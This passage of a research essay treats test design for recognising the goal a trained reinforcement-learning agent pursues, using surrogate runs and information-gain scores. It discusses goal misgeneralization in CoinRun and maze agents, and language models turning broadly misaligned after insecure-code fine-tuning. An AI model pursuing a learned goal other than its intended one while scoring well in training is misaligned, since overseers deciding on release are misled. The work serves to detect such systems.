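Golovin and colleagues also offer a rule that looks only one step ahead but still chooses the plain fork. The tester pairs every policy with every policy trained on a different goal, and weights each pair by the product of their probabilities. A test result removes a pair if it rules out at least one of the two policies. The tester always chooses the test that removes the most weight on average, and stops when no pairs remain.

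The example with the two forks has four possible policies and four such pairs. Testing either fork rules out two policies and removes three pairs, and testing the other then removes the last pair. If tests require equal resources and have deterministic outcomes, the average number of tests is at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times the minimum, where p is the probability of the least likely policy. For 20 equally likely surrogates, this limit is about seven times the minimum, a weak but useful guarantee.

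The rule assumes that testing will continue until the goal is known, so it can select a poor test when only one remains. Among the same four policies, suppose one of the coin-seeking policies behaves differently from the other three on some test. That test removes only 2.5 pairs on average, so the rule selects the plain fork instead. But the test gives 0.311 bits of information about the goal, while the plain fork gives none. The tester should therefore choose the last test by its marginal EIG.

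Chen and colleagues show that the obvious way to account for chance within an episode can favour pure noise. This method shrinks a pair's weight according to how improbable the result was for its two members, instead of removing the pair. In their example with three hypotheses, a coin toss scores 0.18 and a test that gives real information scores 0.112, because an outcome with probability one half shrinks every weight. Their algorithm penalizes a hypothesis only if the result wasn't its most likely outcome, and subtracts an offset so that uninformative tests score zero. They prove that it is near-optimal when outcomes are binary and the amount of noise in a test is the same for every hypothesis. Trained policies may not satisfy the second condition, since one surrogate may act consistently where another acts erratically.

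### Reweighting the surrogates after each result

With any planner, the tester has to update the probabilities of both the surrogates and the goals after each result. After the plain fork, the probability of each goal is still 50%. A tester who kept only that number would lose what the fork revealed about the habit, and the switching fork would still look worthless. Foster warns that updating only beliefs about the quantity of interest isn't enough in such cases.

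The update itself is Bayes' rule, as Chen and colleagues apply it to their hypotheses. Applying it to training runs appears to be new.

1. Give each of the K surrogates for goal g a starting weight of p(g)/K.
2. Score the remaining tests using these weights, and run the chosen one on the tested system.
3. Multiply each surrogate's weight by the probability of the observed outcome for that surrogate.
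4. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they add up to 1.
5. Add up the weights of each goal's surrogates to get the probability of that goal, and return to step 2.

In the fork example, four surrogates start with a weight of 0.25 each. If the system takes the upper path at the plain fork, the weights of the two upper-habit surrogates rise to 0.5 each and the other two weights fall to zero. The switching fork then scores a full bit.

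After any number of tests, the result equals that of the shared-seed formula with the trained surrogates standing in for all possible seeds. The tester estimates the probabilities in step 3 from each surrogate's own episodes, adding a small amount to every count, as before, to avoid zeros. The tester can use earlier results to choose later tests without any correction, because the choice depends only on results already included in the calculation.

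### When only one or two runs still fit

Each result that reveals a habit reduces the number of surrogates that still resemble the tested system. Suppose there are three habits, each present in half of the policies and independent of the others. They divide the policies into eight equally common types, so of ten surrogates per goal, an average of only 1.25 will match the system on all three. The next prediction for each goal then depends almost entirely on one or two runs, which brings back the problem of having one surrogate per goal.

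One goal may also have a matching surrogate while the other has none. With ten runs per goal and three tests that reveal only habits, the chance of this is 39%. If each surrogate plays 20 episodes and the tester adds half an episode to each count, the probability assigned to the goal with the match will typically be over 90%, even though the three tests gave no information about the goal. With 40 runs per goal, the chance of such a mismatch falls to about 1%, but at 30 hours per run, training 80 surrogates would take one processor 100 days. Each further habit of this kind doubles the number of runs needed.

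A simple warning sign is the effective number of runs for each goal,

$$K_{\text{eff}}(g) = \frac{\left(\sum_k w_k\right)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2},$$

where the sums cover only that goal's surrogates. Ten equal weights give 10. If one surrogate has 90% of a goal's weight and nine others share the rest, the result is about 1.2. The tester should calculate this separately for each goal after every test, because a healthy total can hide a goal with one surviving run.

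The effective number doesn't show whether the surviving runs fit well. If no surrogate resembles the system, all of them may predict its behaviour equally badly and keep equal weights. So the tester should also record the probability of each observed outcome before the test, averaged over the weighted surrogates. A series of outcomes that were unlikely under every surrogate suggests that the system has tendencies that none of them share.

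Rehearsals can catch both problems before the tester tests the real system. The tester picks one surrogate, pretends not to know its goal, and runs the whole procedure on it using the other surrogates, leaving out one run for each goal as before. Repeating this for every surrogate shows how often the procedure identifies the right goal and whether its stated confidence is justified. In the case of three habits and ten runs per goal, about one rehearsal in five would end with a confident wrong answer.

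If a few surrogates end up with nearly all the weight, the tester can add more, even after testing has begun. The tester runs each new surrogate on the tests already used and computes its weight from the probabilities it gives to the recorded outcomes. Recording less detail takes less work. An outcome such as "turned back for the coin" can leave out a habit that doesn't help to interpret any other test, so that surrogates that differ only in that habit keep their weight.

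## Choosing how far from training to test

If a tester tries to avoid habits that come from the seed by keeping only the tests on which all surrogates for the same goal agree, most of those tests will be close to training, where surrogates for rival goals tend to agree as well.

Both kinds of agreement have the same cause. Training corrects differences between runs only on the training levels. The candidate goals are ones that would have earned high reward on those levels, so they mostly predict the same behaviour there.

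Farther from training, the behaviours that the candidate goals predict can differ more, but so can the behaviours of models trained with different random seeds. The best test is usually at an intermediate distance, which depends on which of these two differences grows faster.

*Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (Kasumba, Yu and colleagues, 2024) measures how long rival goals can look alike. Its measure, "worst-case distinctiveness", is the largest number of steps an agent can take before its actions reveal its goal. On an original CoinRun level, the rival goals look alike for the whole level. The paper reduces the number by editing the environment, for example by blocking squares in a grid so that the routes to two goals separate earlier. A tester could likewise look for small edits that make the goals diverge but leave the rest of the level familiar. However,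 the measure compares only one predicted path per goal. If each path came from a single surrogate, a fork caused only by different seeds would count as revealing the goal.

### A score that rises and then falls

A toy model shows how the score can depend on distance. Suppose the tester records one number y from a test at distance d from training, and

$$y = g\,d + s\,d^2 + \varepsilon.$$

Here the goal g and the seed's effect s are independent standard normal variables, and ε is random variation within the episode, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The surrogates and the tested system have the same training in this model, so a single distance d applies to both. At d = 0, on a training level, neither the goal nor the seed affects the outcome. As d increases, the seed's influence on the outcome starts smaller than the goal's but grows faster.

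This is the single reading from earlier, with a = d and b = d², so the marginal EIG is

$$I(g;y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1+\frac{d^2}{d^4+0.04}\right).$$

| Distance d | Marginal EIG (bits) | Seed term (bits) | Joint EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 2.35 | 2.84 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 4.32 | 4.48 |

The marginal EIG peaks near d = 0.45, where the seed's effect has grown as large as the noise. A tester who minimizes within-goal spread picks d = 0 and learns nothing. Maximizing the joint EIG instead selects the farthest test available, which at d = 2 is no more informative about the goal than a test at d = 0.1.

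Allowing a little spread across seeds is better than allowing none, but a strict limit still loses information. If the tester rejects every test on which the seed's effect has a standard deviation above 0.05, the farthest remaining test is at d = 0.22 and gives 0.56 bits, compared with the 0.90 bits available.

The best distance also depends on how many episodes the system will play. Averaging 16 episodes cuts the noise to 0.05 but leaves the seed's effect unchanged, because the system has the same seed every time. The peak score then rises to 1.73 bits and occurs closer to training, at d = 0.22. At d = 1 the extra episodes raise the score only from 0.49 to 0.50 bits. A tester who can replay each test many times should therefore test closer to training than one who gets a single episode.

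This holds only if the seed's effect grows faster than the goal's. With s d in place of s d², the two grow at the same rate, and the score is 0.13 bits at d = 0.1, 0.44 at d = 0.45 and 0.49 at d = 1. It keeps rising towards 0.5 bits, so going farther does no harm but soon adds little. If the seed's effect grew more slowly than the goal's, the score would rise without limit. The tester therefore needs to know the two growth rates before deciding how far to go.

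Once the surrogates exist, estimating the two variances takes little extra work. The tester picks something adjustable, such as the coin's distance from the end wall, and makes a level for each setting. The tester then plots the variance between goals and the variance among surrogates for the same goal against that setting. As before, chance differences inflate the variance between goals most where surrogates for the same goal vary most. In the toy model at d = 2, the true variance due to the goal is 4. With four surrogates per goal, chance differences between the groups' averages add about 4 more, which raises the estimated score to 0.29 bits from a true value of 0.16. Scoring on held-out runs therefore matters most for tests far from training.

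### Two distances

The surrogates have to train on levels where the candidate goals lead to different behaviour, so a test that is new to the tested system may be fairly familiar to the surrogates.

A misgeneralized goal can show only on levels unlike those the tested system trained on, because the system keeps behaving well on familiar ones. A level's distance from the surrogates' own training affects how much surrogates for the same goal differ. A tester can therefore get these surrogates to agree on levels far from the tested system's training by training them on a wider range of levels.

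Broader training extends reliable behaviour gradually. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained policies to find cheese in a maze, then tested each on 122 mazes with the same walls and starting point but different cheese positions. With more separating levels in training, the policy found the cheese in a larger part of the maze. They mapped these results for only one of their eight seeds per setting. A similar map for every surrogate would show a tester where same-goal surrogates agree.

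The drawback is that the surrogates become less like the tested system. A surrogate trained with coins in odd places has lost habits that the tested system may still have, because the system's own training did not correct them.

The toy model shows how misleading this can be. Here d is the distance from the tested system's training. Suppose broad training makes the surrogates agree out to d = 1. Beyond that, their spread grows with (d − 1)², while the seed's effect on systems trained like the tested one still grows with d². A tester relying on the surrogates would choose a test at about d = 1.26 and expect 2.60 bits from it, but it would actually give 0.35 bits. The tester would also mistake a habit of the system for evidence about its goal.

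### How fast runs diverge away from training

Most measurements of how training runs diverge come from classifiers. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. On familiar kinds of sentence, accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. They also tested pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

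Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, separates real differences between training runs from chance differences due to which images a test set contains. He estimates how much the runs' scores would vary if their errors on different images were independent, and attributes only the excess to the runs themselves. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the remaining standard deviation in accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on the usual test images, 0.071 on a second set meant to resemble them, and 0.257 on a set of sketches. The spread was high on exactly the test sets that differed significantly from the training data, and Jordan says the reason is unknown.

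Surrogates may disagree even on a single familiar level. In another of Jordan's experiments, with 60,000 runs on small images, the runs had almost equal overall accuracy, but only about 36% of them got one test image right and 61% got another right.

In unfamiliar situations too, models with similar accuracy can disagree on individual cases. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, with different seeds. They tested the copies on ImageNet and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and arrangements. The standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.1 percentage points on ImageNet and 0.2 on ObjectNet, but two copies gave different answers on 16.0% of ImageNet images and 50.9% of ObjectNet images. For a larger classifier, pre-trained on far more data, the disagreement rates were 6.4% and 25.3%.

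Much of that increase may reflect lost skill. ResNet-50's error rate rose from 24.1% to 74.1%, and disagreement was about two thirds of the error rate on both sets. For the larger classifier, it was about half the error rate on both. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) reports a closer match, with disagreement roughly equal to error even for many pairs of training and test domains, such as training on artworks and testing on cartoons. The growth of disagreement among failing classifiers is a poor guide for a tester who wants to compare policies that stay skilled but pursue different things.

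The classifier studies may also understate the spread because the ImageNet copies all learned from the same photographs, whereas surrogates trained on separate samples of levels can also differ because of their data. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) distinguishes disagreement between models that share a training set from disagreement between models with both separate training sets and separate initial weights.

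Evidence from reinforcement learning is more limited, but it includes a case where most agents kept their skill. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze, changing only the seed, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a line of another colour. When the line was red, most agents strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference. When it was green, many preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. Most agents kept their skill in both tests, measured by how quickly they reached either object. A trained agent normally takes about 4 steps, and a random one takes 96. When the line was blue, some agents lost their skill.

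Changing the line from red to green doesn't obviously move the test farther from training, yet it greatly increased the disagreement. D'Amour and colleagues found something similar with damaged images. At the highest intensity of each kind of damage, the standard deviation of ResNet-50's accuracy was 0.3 percentage points for changed brightness and 2.4 for pixelation. A single number for distance will therefore miss much of this variation, so the tester should measure the spread separately for each kind of change.

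In robotics, a change of setting can matter even when every run looks successful in training. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies trained in simulation to put a peg into a hole. With some seeds, the robot learned to drop the peg above the hole and grasp it again at a better angle. This worked in simulation but tended to fail on a real robot because it needed precise timing. The researchers added random noise to the actions in simulation, picked the policy that coped best, and found that how well a policy coped with the noise was a good predictor of its real-world performance. A small disturbance to the training setting can therefore give some warning of which habits will matter in settings farther from it.

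To place a test on the toy model's curve, a tester also has to know how much the reward matters compared with the seed. *Why2Speak* (2026) gives a rare side-by-side comparison, with three runs trained on an accuracy reward and three on a faithfulness reward. On a measure called the dependence gap, the accuracy runs scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the faithfulness runs scored +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The two averages differ by less than 0.06, while the accuracy runs alone span 0.18. With only one run per reward, a tester could have found either reward scoring higher, depending on the seeds. The comparison covers only one setting, though, and none of these studies measures how the differences between rewards and between seeds change as the tests move away from training. Nobody seems to have measured whether real policies have a peak like the toy model's.

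### A rare goal that near tests can't reveal

When the tester can run several tests, the marginal EIG can lead outwards from near tests to far ones. In an invented example, the candidate goals are

- **A**, get the coin (probability 0.5);
- **B**, reach the end of the level (0.4);
- **C**, keep the coin away from other players (0.1).

The near test puts the coin halfway along an ordinary level. Every B surrogate runs past the coin, and every A surrogate goes to it. Every C surrogate also goes to it, because C leads to the same behaviour as A when there are no other players on the level. The far test adds a second player, which the tested system has never met and the surrogates have met only occasionally. In this test, 80% of C runs block the other player, compared with 20% of A and B runs.

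The near test always reveals whether the system has goal B, so its marginal EIG is the entropy of a 40–60 split, or 0.971 bits. The far test's marginal EIG is 0.105 bits, so the tester runs the near test first. With probability 0.4, the system has goal B and testing ends there.

If the system goes to the coin, A and C are left, with probabilities of 5/6 and 1/6. Repeating the near test would now give zero bits, because both remaining goals lead to the same result. The far test's score has risen to 0.159 bits, so the tester runs it next. The probability of C rises from 17% to 44% if the system blocks the other player and falls to 5% if it doesn't.

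A tester who accepts only tests on which surrogates for the same goal fully agree will keep the near test and reject the far one, where they disagree. The probability of C then stays at 17%, however long the testing continues.

One far test still leaves a lot of doubt. Repeating it adds nothing if each run always blocks or never does, but a second far test helps if it depends on a different habit. With the same 80% and 20% rates and an unrelated habit, seeing the distinctive behaviour on both tests would raise C to 76%.

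### Making sure that far tests get run

In that example, the tester reached the far test because the near test could provide no more information. On a real menu of tests, many near tests may keep making small distinctions between common goals until the budget runs out. A tester who can run only one test will choose the near one, which doesn't distinguish A from C. Possible remedies are to reserve tests for each distance, to weight the goals by harm, and to train the surrogates more broadly.

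**Distance quotas.** The tester sorts the menu into bands by distance from the tested system's training, reserves at least one test for each band, and uses the marginal EIG to choose within a band. The closest published method is what D'Amour and colleagues call a stratified evaluation, which splits a test set by some feature and compares performance across the parts. They used it on ten models that diagnose eye disease from photographs of the retina, testing each camera type separately. Two of the models were almost equally well calibrated on the four camera types used in training, but their calibration differed markedly on a fifth type not used in training, a difference that an overall average could have hidden.

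A quota will sometimes waste a test, since a far band may contain only tests that separate seeds. Its main advantage is that it doesn't depend on the list of candidate goals. If every listed goal predicts the same behaviour on a far test, the test's marginal EIG is zero, and a tester who relies on the score will never run it. A quota can lead the tester to run it anyway, and if the system does something that none of the surrogates do, the tester learns that the list or the surrogates are wrong. Different kinds of change can produce very different amounts of spread at the same severity, so it makes sense to give each kind its own bands.

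**Weighting by harm.** Suppose goal C is much more harmful than the others. In this example, we can't account for that by multiplying C's probability by some factor when scoring tests and then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1, because no factor makes the far test score higher than the near test. With a factor of 20, the near test scores 0.579 bits and the far test 0.240. The near test still gets credit for separating B perfectly from everything else, whether or not that distinction matters.

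It works better to score only information about whether the goal is C. By that measure, the near test provides 0.079 bits and the far test 0.105. The near test still provides some information because it can rule out C by showing that the goal is B.

If the tester has to decide whether to release the system, the tester can include the losses from wrong decisions directly in the score. For example, the loss might be 10 for releasing a system with goal C, 1 for holding back a system with either other goal, and 0 for the right decision. Without a test, the best choice is to hold the system back, at an expected loss of 0.9. The near test lowers the expected loss to 0.50 and the far test to 0.38.

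| Score | Near test | Far test |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal EIG, before any test (bits) | 0.971 | 0.105 |
| Marginal EIG, after ruling out B (bits) | 0 | 0.159 |
| Information on whether the goal is C (bits) | 0.079 | 0.105 |
| Reduction in expected loss | 0.40 | 0.52 |

With these probabilities, the far test is the better choice when a wrong release is between about 2 and 16 times as bad as holding back a harmless system. Above that range, the near test is better again, because the far test misses one C system in five and each miss does more harm. If a wrong release counts as a loss of 20, for example, the far test reduces the expected loss by only 0.32, while the near test reduces it by 0.40.

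Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a related idea in training. They define regret as the reward a policy loses compared with the best possible policy on the same level. An adversary chooses levels where the current policy's regret is high, so if the policy ignores the cheese, the adversary gives it more levels with the cheese in unusual places. In the corner maze, ordinary training needed such levels to make up about 10% of the training levels, whereas every regret-based method they tried worked with 1%.

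Their difficulties would affect testers too. One version of the adversary could only replay levels it had already drawn at random, so it often missed very rare ones. Harm weighting, similarly, can only choose among tests that somebody has proposed. Regret is also hard to estimate. The practical version of the method used the best score ever seen on a level in place of the best possible score. In the maze with keys and chests, high scores on the important levels were unlikely to occur by chance, and training with the most flexible adversary and this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

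**Training the surrogates more broadly** makes their predictions for far tests more definite. In the three-goal example, it might turn the 80% and 20% into 95% and 5%. The far test would then score 0.298 bits at the start, still below the near test but nearly three times its earlier score. The improvement is real only if the tested system also acts on its goal that consistently, and narrow training gives no reason to expect that it does. Unlike a quota, broader surrogate training also doesn't help when a goal is missing from the list.

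The remedies address different problems, so a tester can combine them. A quota is the easiest way to protect against an incomplete list, and the loss-based score is the best harm weighting when there is a definite decision to make. Broad training needs the most caution because it can make every far test look better than it is.

### Agreement that doesn't come from the goal

Runs may also behave alike because they share an architecture, a training algorithm or a way of processing images. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line was in the way. They report that the behaviour in their experiments was consistent across several training seeds. This looks like a stable preference for colour over shape.

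Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that shrinking the image for the agent made line objects invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects to remove this handicap, and their first agent still preferred the gem to the red line, so the handicap can't be the whole explanation. Agreement across seeds could not have shown this, because every seed had the same handicap and retraining repeats whatever the runs have in common.

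The training algorithm can also produce agreement between runs. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make separate runs behave alike. They measure the difference between two runs' action probabilities, averaged over the states that trained policies visit, and point out that a policy that always does the same thing would score perfectly. Their method rewards randomness in a policy's actions, more strongly where its estimates of the actions' values are uncertain. This pulls every run towards the same uniform policy. Across 18 simulated control tasks, the method reduced the differences between runs by about a factor of 100 without lowering performance.

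Using this method on surrogates to remove the within-goal spread would be a mistake unless the developers trained the tested system in the same way, because the surrogates would lose their habits while the tested system kept its own. The method could also make surrogates for rival goals harder to tell apart. Hussing and colleagues prove that two policies stay close if the pull towards randomness is strong enough compared with the difference between their action values, and their proof doesn't require the two sets of values to come from the same reward.

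McCoy and colleagues suggest that reducing the variation they found may require models with stronger inductive biases. Such models would agree more, but they could all agree on the wrong thing. In the original CoinRun experiments, separately trained agents made the same mistake of ignoring the coin after it was moved. Disagreement roughly matches error for many classifiers, but low disagreement among these agents would have been falsely reassuring.

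Agreement of this kind does not raise the marginal EIG if it extends to every candidate goal. So the tester should always compare the agreement within one goal with the behaviour of surrogates for the others. If ten coin-goal surrogates all turn back at a certain spot and the ten end-goal surrogates do too, turning back there does not distinguish the two goals.

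## When runs trained on the same reward pursue different goals

All these scores rely on labeling a surrogate by its training reward. A surrogate rewarded for getting coins counts as a "get the coin" surrogate. But people test finished systems because a policy can learn a goal other than the one its reward describes, and surrogates are policies too. Shah and colleagues point out that an agent with the wrong goal can still do well in training, so a good training score doesn't show that a surrogate learned the goal it is labeled with.

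Besides mislabeling some runs, the marginal EIG can undervalue useful tests. Suppose half the runs trained on the coin reward learn to pursue the coin, and the other half learn to pursue the end of the level. A test on which these runs behave differently would show which goal the tested system learned. But the marginal EIG treats the difference as within-goal spread, averages over it, and gives the test a low score. The most serious objection to the method is that averaging over seeds discards the variation the tester is looking for.

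### A hundred agents and a yellow line

The best evidence that runs trained on the same reward can pursue different goals comes from the maze experiments of Ramanauskas and Şimşek. In the maze they started from, an agent trained to reach a yellow line later chose a yellow gem over a red line. They simplified this maze until it was practical to train many agents. Each maze is a 5 × 5 grid without dead ends, so the agent can always reach one object without crossing the other. The gem and the line are exactly the same yellow. One training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor, down from 40 hours.

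The 100 agents described earlier learned to reach a yellow line and then chose between a yellow gem and a line of another colour. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, and its seed determined both its initial weights and its training levels. In each test, all 100 played the same 1,000 new levels.

The researchers measured preference by how often an agent reached one object before the other. An agent can also step on an object by accident. In a maze with a yellow line and an invisible object, the agent stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the line. An agent that wants only the gem should therefore reach it first in about 80% of episodes, not 100%. With 1,000 episodes per test, chance within episodes moves an agent's rate by only about 1.5 points, so it can't explain the gap between an agent at 80% and one at 20%. A rate near 50% is harder to interpret because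 the agent may go to whichever object is nearer.

The agents fairly uniformly preferred the gem in the test with the red line but were divided in the test with the green line, and most kept their skill in both. So agents with the same reward, the same training procedure and similar skill went after different things.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the agents were mostly choosing between colour channels, though they seemed to be choosing between colour and shape. The agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line using mainly the red grid or mainly the green one, and training rewards both equally. An agent that relies on green will detect a green line, while one that relies on red will detect the yellow gem. They suspect that the red line gave a more uniform result because the textured backgrounds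 contain more of some colours than others.

To check this, the researchers trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds. The results for the red and green lines became much more alike. When the agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. An agent that relies on green should prefer both the green line and the yellow gem to the red line, since the red line doesn't appear in the green grid. Across the 100 agents, the first preference explained 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56), a weaker relationship than the researchers had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, as if it had learned something about both colour and shape.

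The explanation is also based only on the agents' choices, since the researchers didn't examine their networks. Another 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background, where the line appears in only one channel, so the agents had no choice of channel. The researchers expected no misgeneralization, but when they offered these agents a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each. The researchers can't explain this result. They also caution that the simplified maze may not be varied enough for agents to learn anything general, and that real images rarely contain such pure colours.

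### Rare goals and larger models

In the last batch, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three colour channels. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects and searched the results for outliers using several clustering and anomaly-detection tools. Only one of the 512 was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than a random agent when both lines were red, green or blue, and strongly favoured purple lines.

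A search through that many measurements will always find something unusual, and a single case is weak evidence of how common such agents are. For one case in 512, the standard 95% interval extends from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. But if one run in 500 does learn an odd goal, ten surrogates have only a 2% chance of including an example. For a 95% chance, the tester would need about 1,500 runs. Those would take about 1,000 hours of computing in the small maze, or about five years on one processor in CoinRun, where each run takes 30 hours.

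Language models provide some similar evidence. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and tested them for harmful answers to unrelated prompts, using copies fine-tuned on secure code for comparison. Two models became broadly misaligned with both of the seeds tried, and three with only one. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap in alignment score was 0.99 with one seed (not statistically significant) and 2.06 with the other (significant). This difference in significance doesn't prove that the two runs differ, and giving harmful answers isn't the same as having a goal. Still, the results suggest that one run is a poor guide to what a training procedure produces.

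The label for an agent's goal can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to chance. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach one object in a maze and then retrained them to reach another. The agents kept some of their preference for the colour and shape of the first object, even when the second object had neither. A label based on the latest reward would leave out this earlier preference.

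### Reward, goal and behaviour

The formula for the marginal EIG uses one letter, G, for both the training reward and the pursued goal. To separate them, write R for the training reward and keep G for the goal that the finished policy pursues. Training turns R into G with some help from the seed, and G then influences the behaviour Y. The prediction for a reward is

$$p(y \mid r) = \sum_g p(g \mid r)\,p(y \mid g, r),$$

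where p(g | r) is the share of training runs on reward r that end up pursuing goal g. A tester who labels surrogates by their reward assumes that this share is 100% for the matching goal.

Suppose every run has the same reward, half the runs learn each of two goals, and a test separates the goals perfectly. The reward R has only one possible value, so the test result Y can't provide any information about it, and I(R;Y) is 0 bits. The goal G starts with 1 bit of uncertainty and the test removes all of it, so I(G;Y) is 1 bit. Testers are usually in a similar position with the system they are testing, because its developers know what reward they used but the goal it learned is uncertain.

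The surrogates normally have several rewards among them. Suppose half have the coin reward and half have the end reward, and that the same share of each group learns the goal matching its reward while the rest learn the other goal. The scores on a test that perfectly separates the pursued goals are as follows.

| Runs that learn the matching goal | Information about the reward, I(R;Y) (bits) | Information about the goal, I(G;Y) (bits) |
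|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.531 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.278 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 1 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows have the same scores for the reward as Test 4 and Test 3 in the four-test example. Test 3 was worthless there because taking the coin was a habit, equally common under both goals. If instead the runs that take the coin do so because they pursue it, Test 3 is a perfect test of the goal. The surrogates behave identically on Test 3 in both cases, so their results on that test alone can't show which case applies.

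The same ambiguity affects the formula that Langosco and colleagues give for inferring a goal from behaviour. It multiplies the starting probability of each reward function by the probability of the agent's path given that reward function. They suggest two ways to estimate the second probability. The first treats the reward function as the goal the agent pursues, and assumes that paths become exponentially more likely as their reward increases. The second, the surrogate approach, treats the reward function as the one the agent was trained on. If agents trained to get the coin often run past it, running past the coin can count as evidence for "get the coin" under the surrogate approach.

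### Grouping runs by what they do

The repair is to split the variation between runs into differences of goal and differences of habit or skill. If the reward and the seed together determine the goal, the chain rule gives

$$I(S;Y \mid R) = I(G;Y \mid R) + I(S;Y \mid R,G).$$

The left side is the spread among runs with the same reward, which the marginal EIG averages away. On the right, the first term is the part due to different goals and the second is the part due to everything else. In the row of the table where 80% of runs learn the matching goal, the spread is 0.722 bits, all of it due to goals. Adding it to the 0.278 bits about the reward gives the full bit about the goal. (The sum works because, in this example, the reward affects behaviour only through the goal.)

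To calculate the two terms, the tester needs to label each run's goal without relying on its reward. The following procedure combines steps from separate studies, and nobody appears to have used it to choose tests.

1. Choose several reference tests on which the candidate goals predict different behaviour, and write the predictions down.
2. Run every surrogate on them and measure both its preference and its skill.
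3. Group the skilled runs by preference, whatever their training reward.
4. Predict how each group will behave on held-out tests that played no part in the grouping, and check.
5. If the groups pass, rescore the remaining tests with the group as the goal label, averaging over the runs within each group.

Measuring skill in step 2 matters because runs with different seeds can fall into distinct groups that differ only in ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained on addition with different seeds fell into two clusters, one good at generalizing to sums of a new length and one poor at it. A tester who didn't measure skill might think the two clusters had learned different goals.

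Some runs won't fit any group. Armstrong and colleagues trained a "prudent" CoinRun agent on the average of two reward functions, one for the coin and one for the end of the level. It got the coin in 65.42% of levels, about halfway between the ordinary agent and the coin-seeking one. To allow for such runs, the tester can give surrogate k a degree of membership q_k(g) in each group and use it as a weight:

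$$p(y \mid g) = \frac{\sum_k q_k(g)\,p(y \mid k)}{\sum_k q_k(g)}.$$

If many runs fall between the candidate goals, it may be better to add the mixture to the list as a separate candidate.

Grouping also makes it useful to train surrogates on the tested system's own reward and levels. Labelling surrogates by reward can't separate goals that earn equal reward on those levels. With groups, the tester can see which goals that training produces and how often. If 14 of 20 such runs pursue the end of the level, 70% is a reasonable starting probability for that goal. This fails when every run learns the same goal, as Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents seem to have done. The tester then needs other surrogates, trained where the rewards differ, to learn how a coin-seeking agent behaves.

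Running the reference tests on the tested system is often the right choice. If most of the effort goes into building tests, that work is already done, and running them on one more policy takes only some extra episodes. Choosing among tests still helps when access to the tested system is scarce. Brown and Young measured each agent's preferences on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, or 27,600 episodes per agent. Surrogates can play that many, but if the developers allow only a few hundred episodes with the tested system, the tester needs to know which pair best represents the rest.

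### The charge of circularity

The groups depend on the tests used to define them. If the tester groups runs by whether they take the upper or lower path at a fork, that fork will separate the groups perfectly and, if the groups are equal in size, score a full bit. Any test that splits the runs consistently can score a full bit this way, so careless regrouping would treat each habit as a "goal" and again favor tests that only separate seeds.

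The held-out tests in step 4 are the main protection. The yellow-line agents show how they would work. Suppose a tester had grouped the first 100 agents by whether they chose the green line or the yellow gem. Those that chose the line would look like line-seekers, which the designer may well have intended. A line-seeker should also choose a red line over a yellow gem. But when the same 100 agents faced that choice, most strongly preferred the gem, and the exceptions the paper describes had no preference. The label "line-seeker" fails this test, whereas reliance on the green channel fits both results.

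Preferences sometimes carry over to new tests. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each of 108 agents, fitted the scores on three quarters of the data, and predicted which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs. They were right 89.73% of the time. This is a good model for step 4, but it isn't a demanding test, because both objects in a held-out pair also appeared in other pairs. It also doesn't show how much preferences vary between runs, because they used one seed for each sequence of training goals. Shape usually mattered more than colour in their mazes, which is another reason not to assume that a preference found in one set-up will hold in another.

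Other differences between seeds carry over from one test to another only in some cases. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) tested image models with five seeds each on three unfamiliar sets of images. In the two set-ups that generalized best, one or two seeds did much worse than the rest on all three sets. In other set-ups, such a gap appeared on only one or two sets. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares how well networks provably resist small changes to their inputs on two test sets. The correlation between the two sets was at least 96.6% for networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but weak for networks trained on another dataset, Mars Frost. These studies measured skill and robustness, not goals, but their results are a good reason to check groups on more than one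 held-out test.

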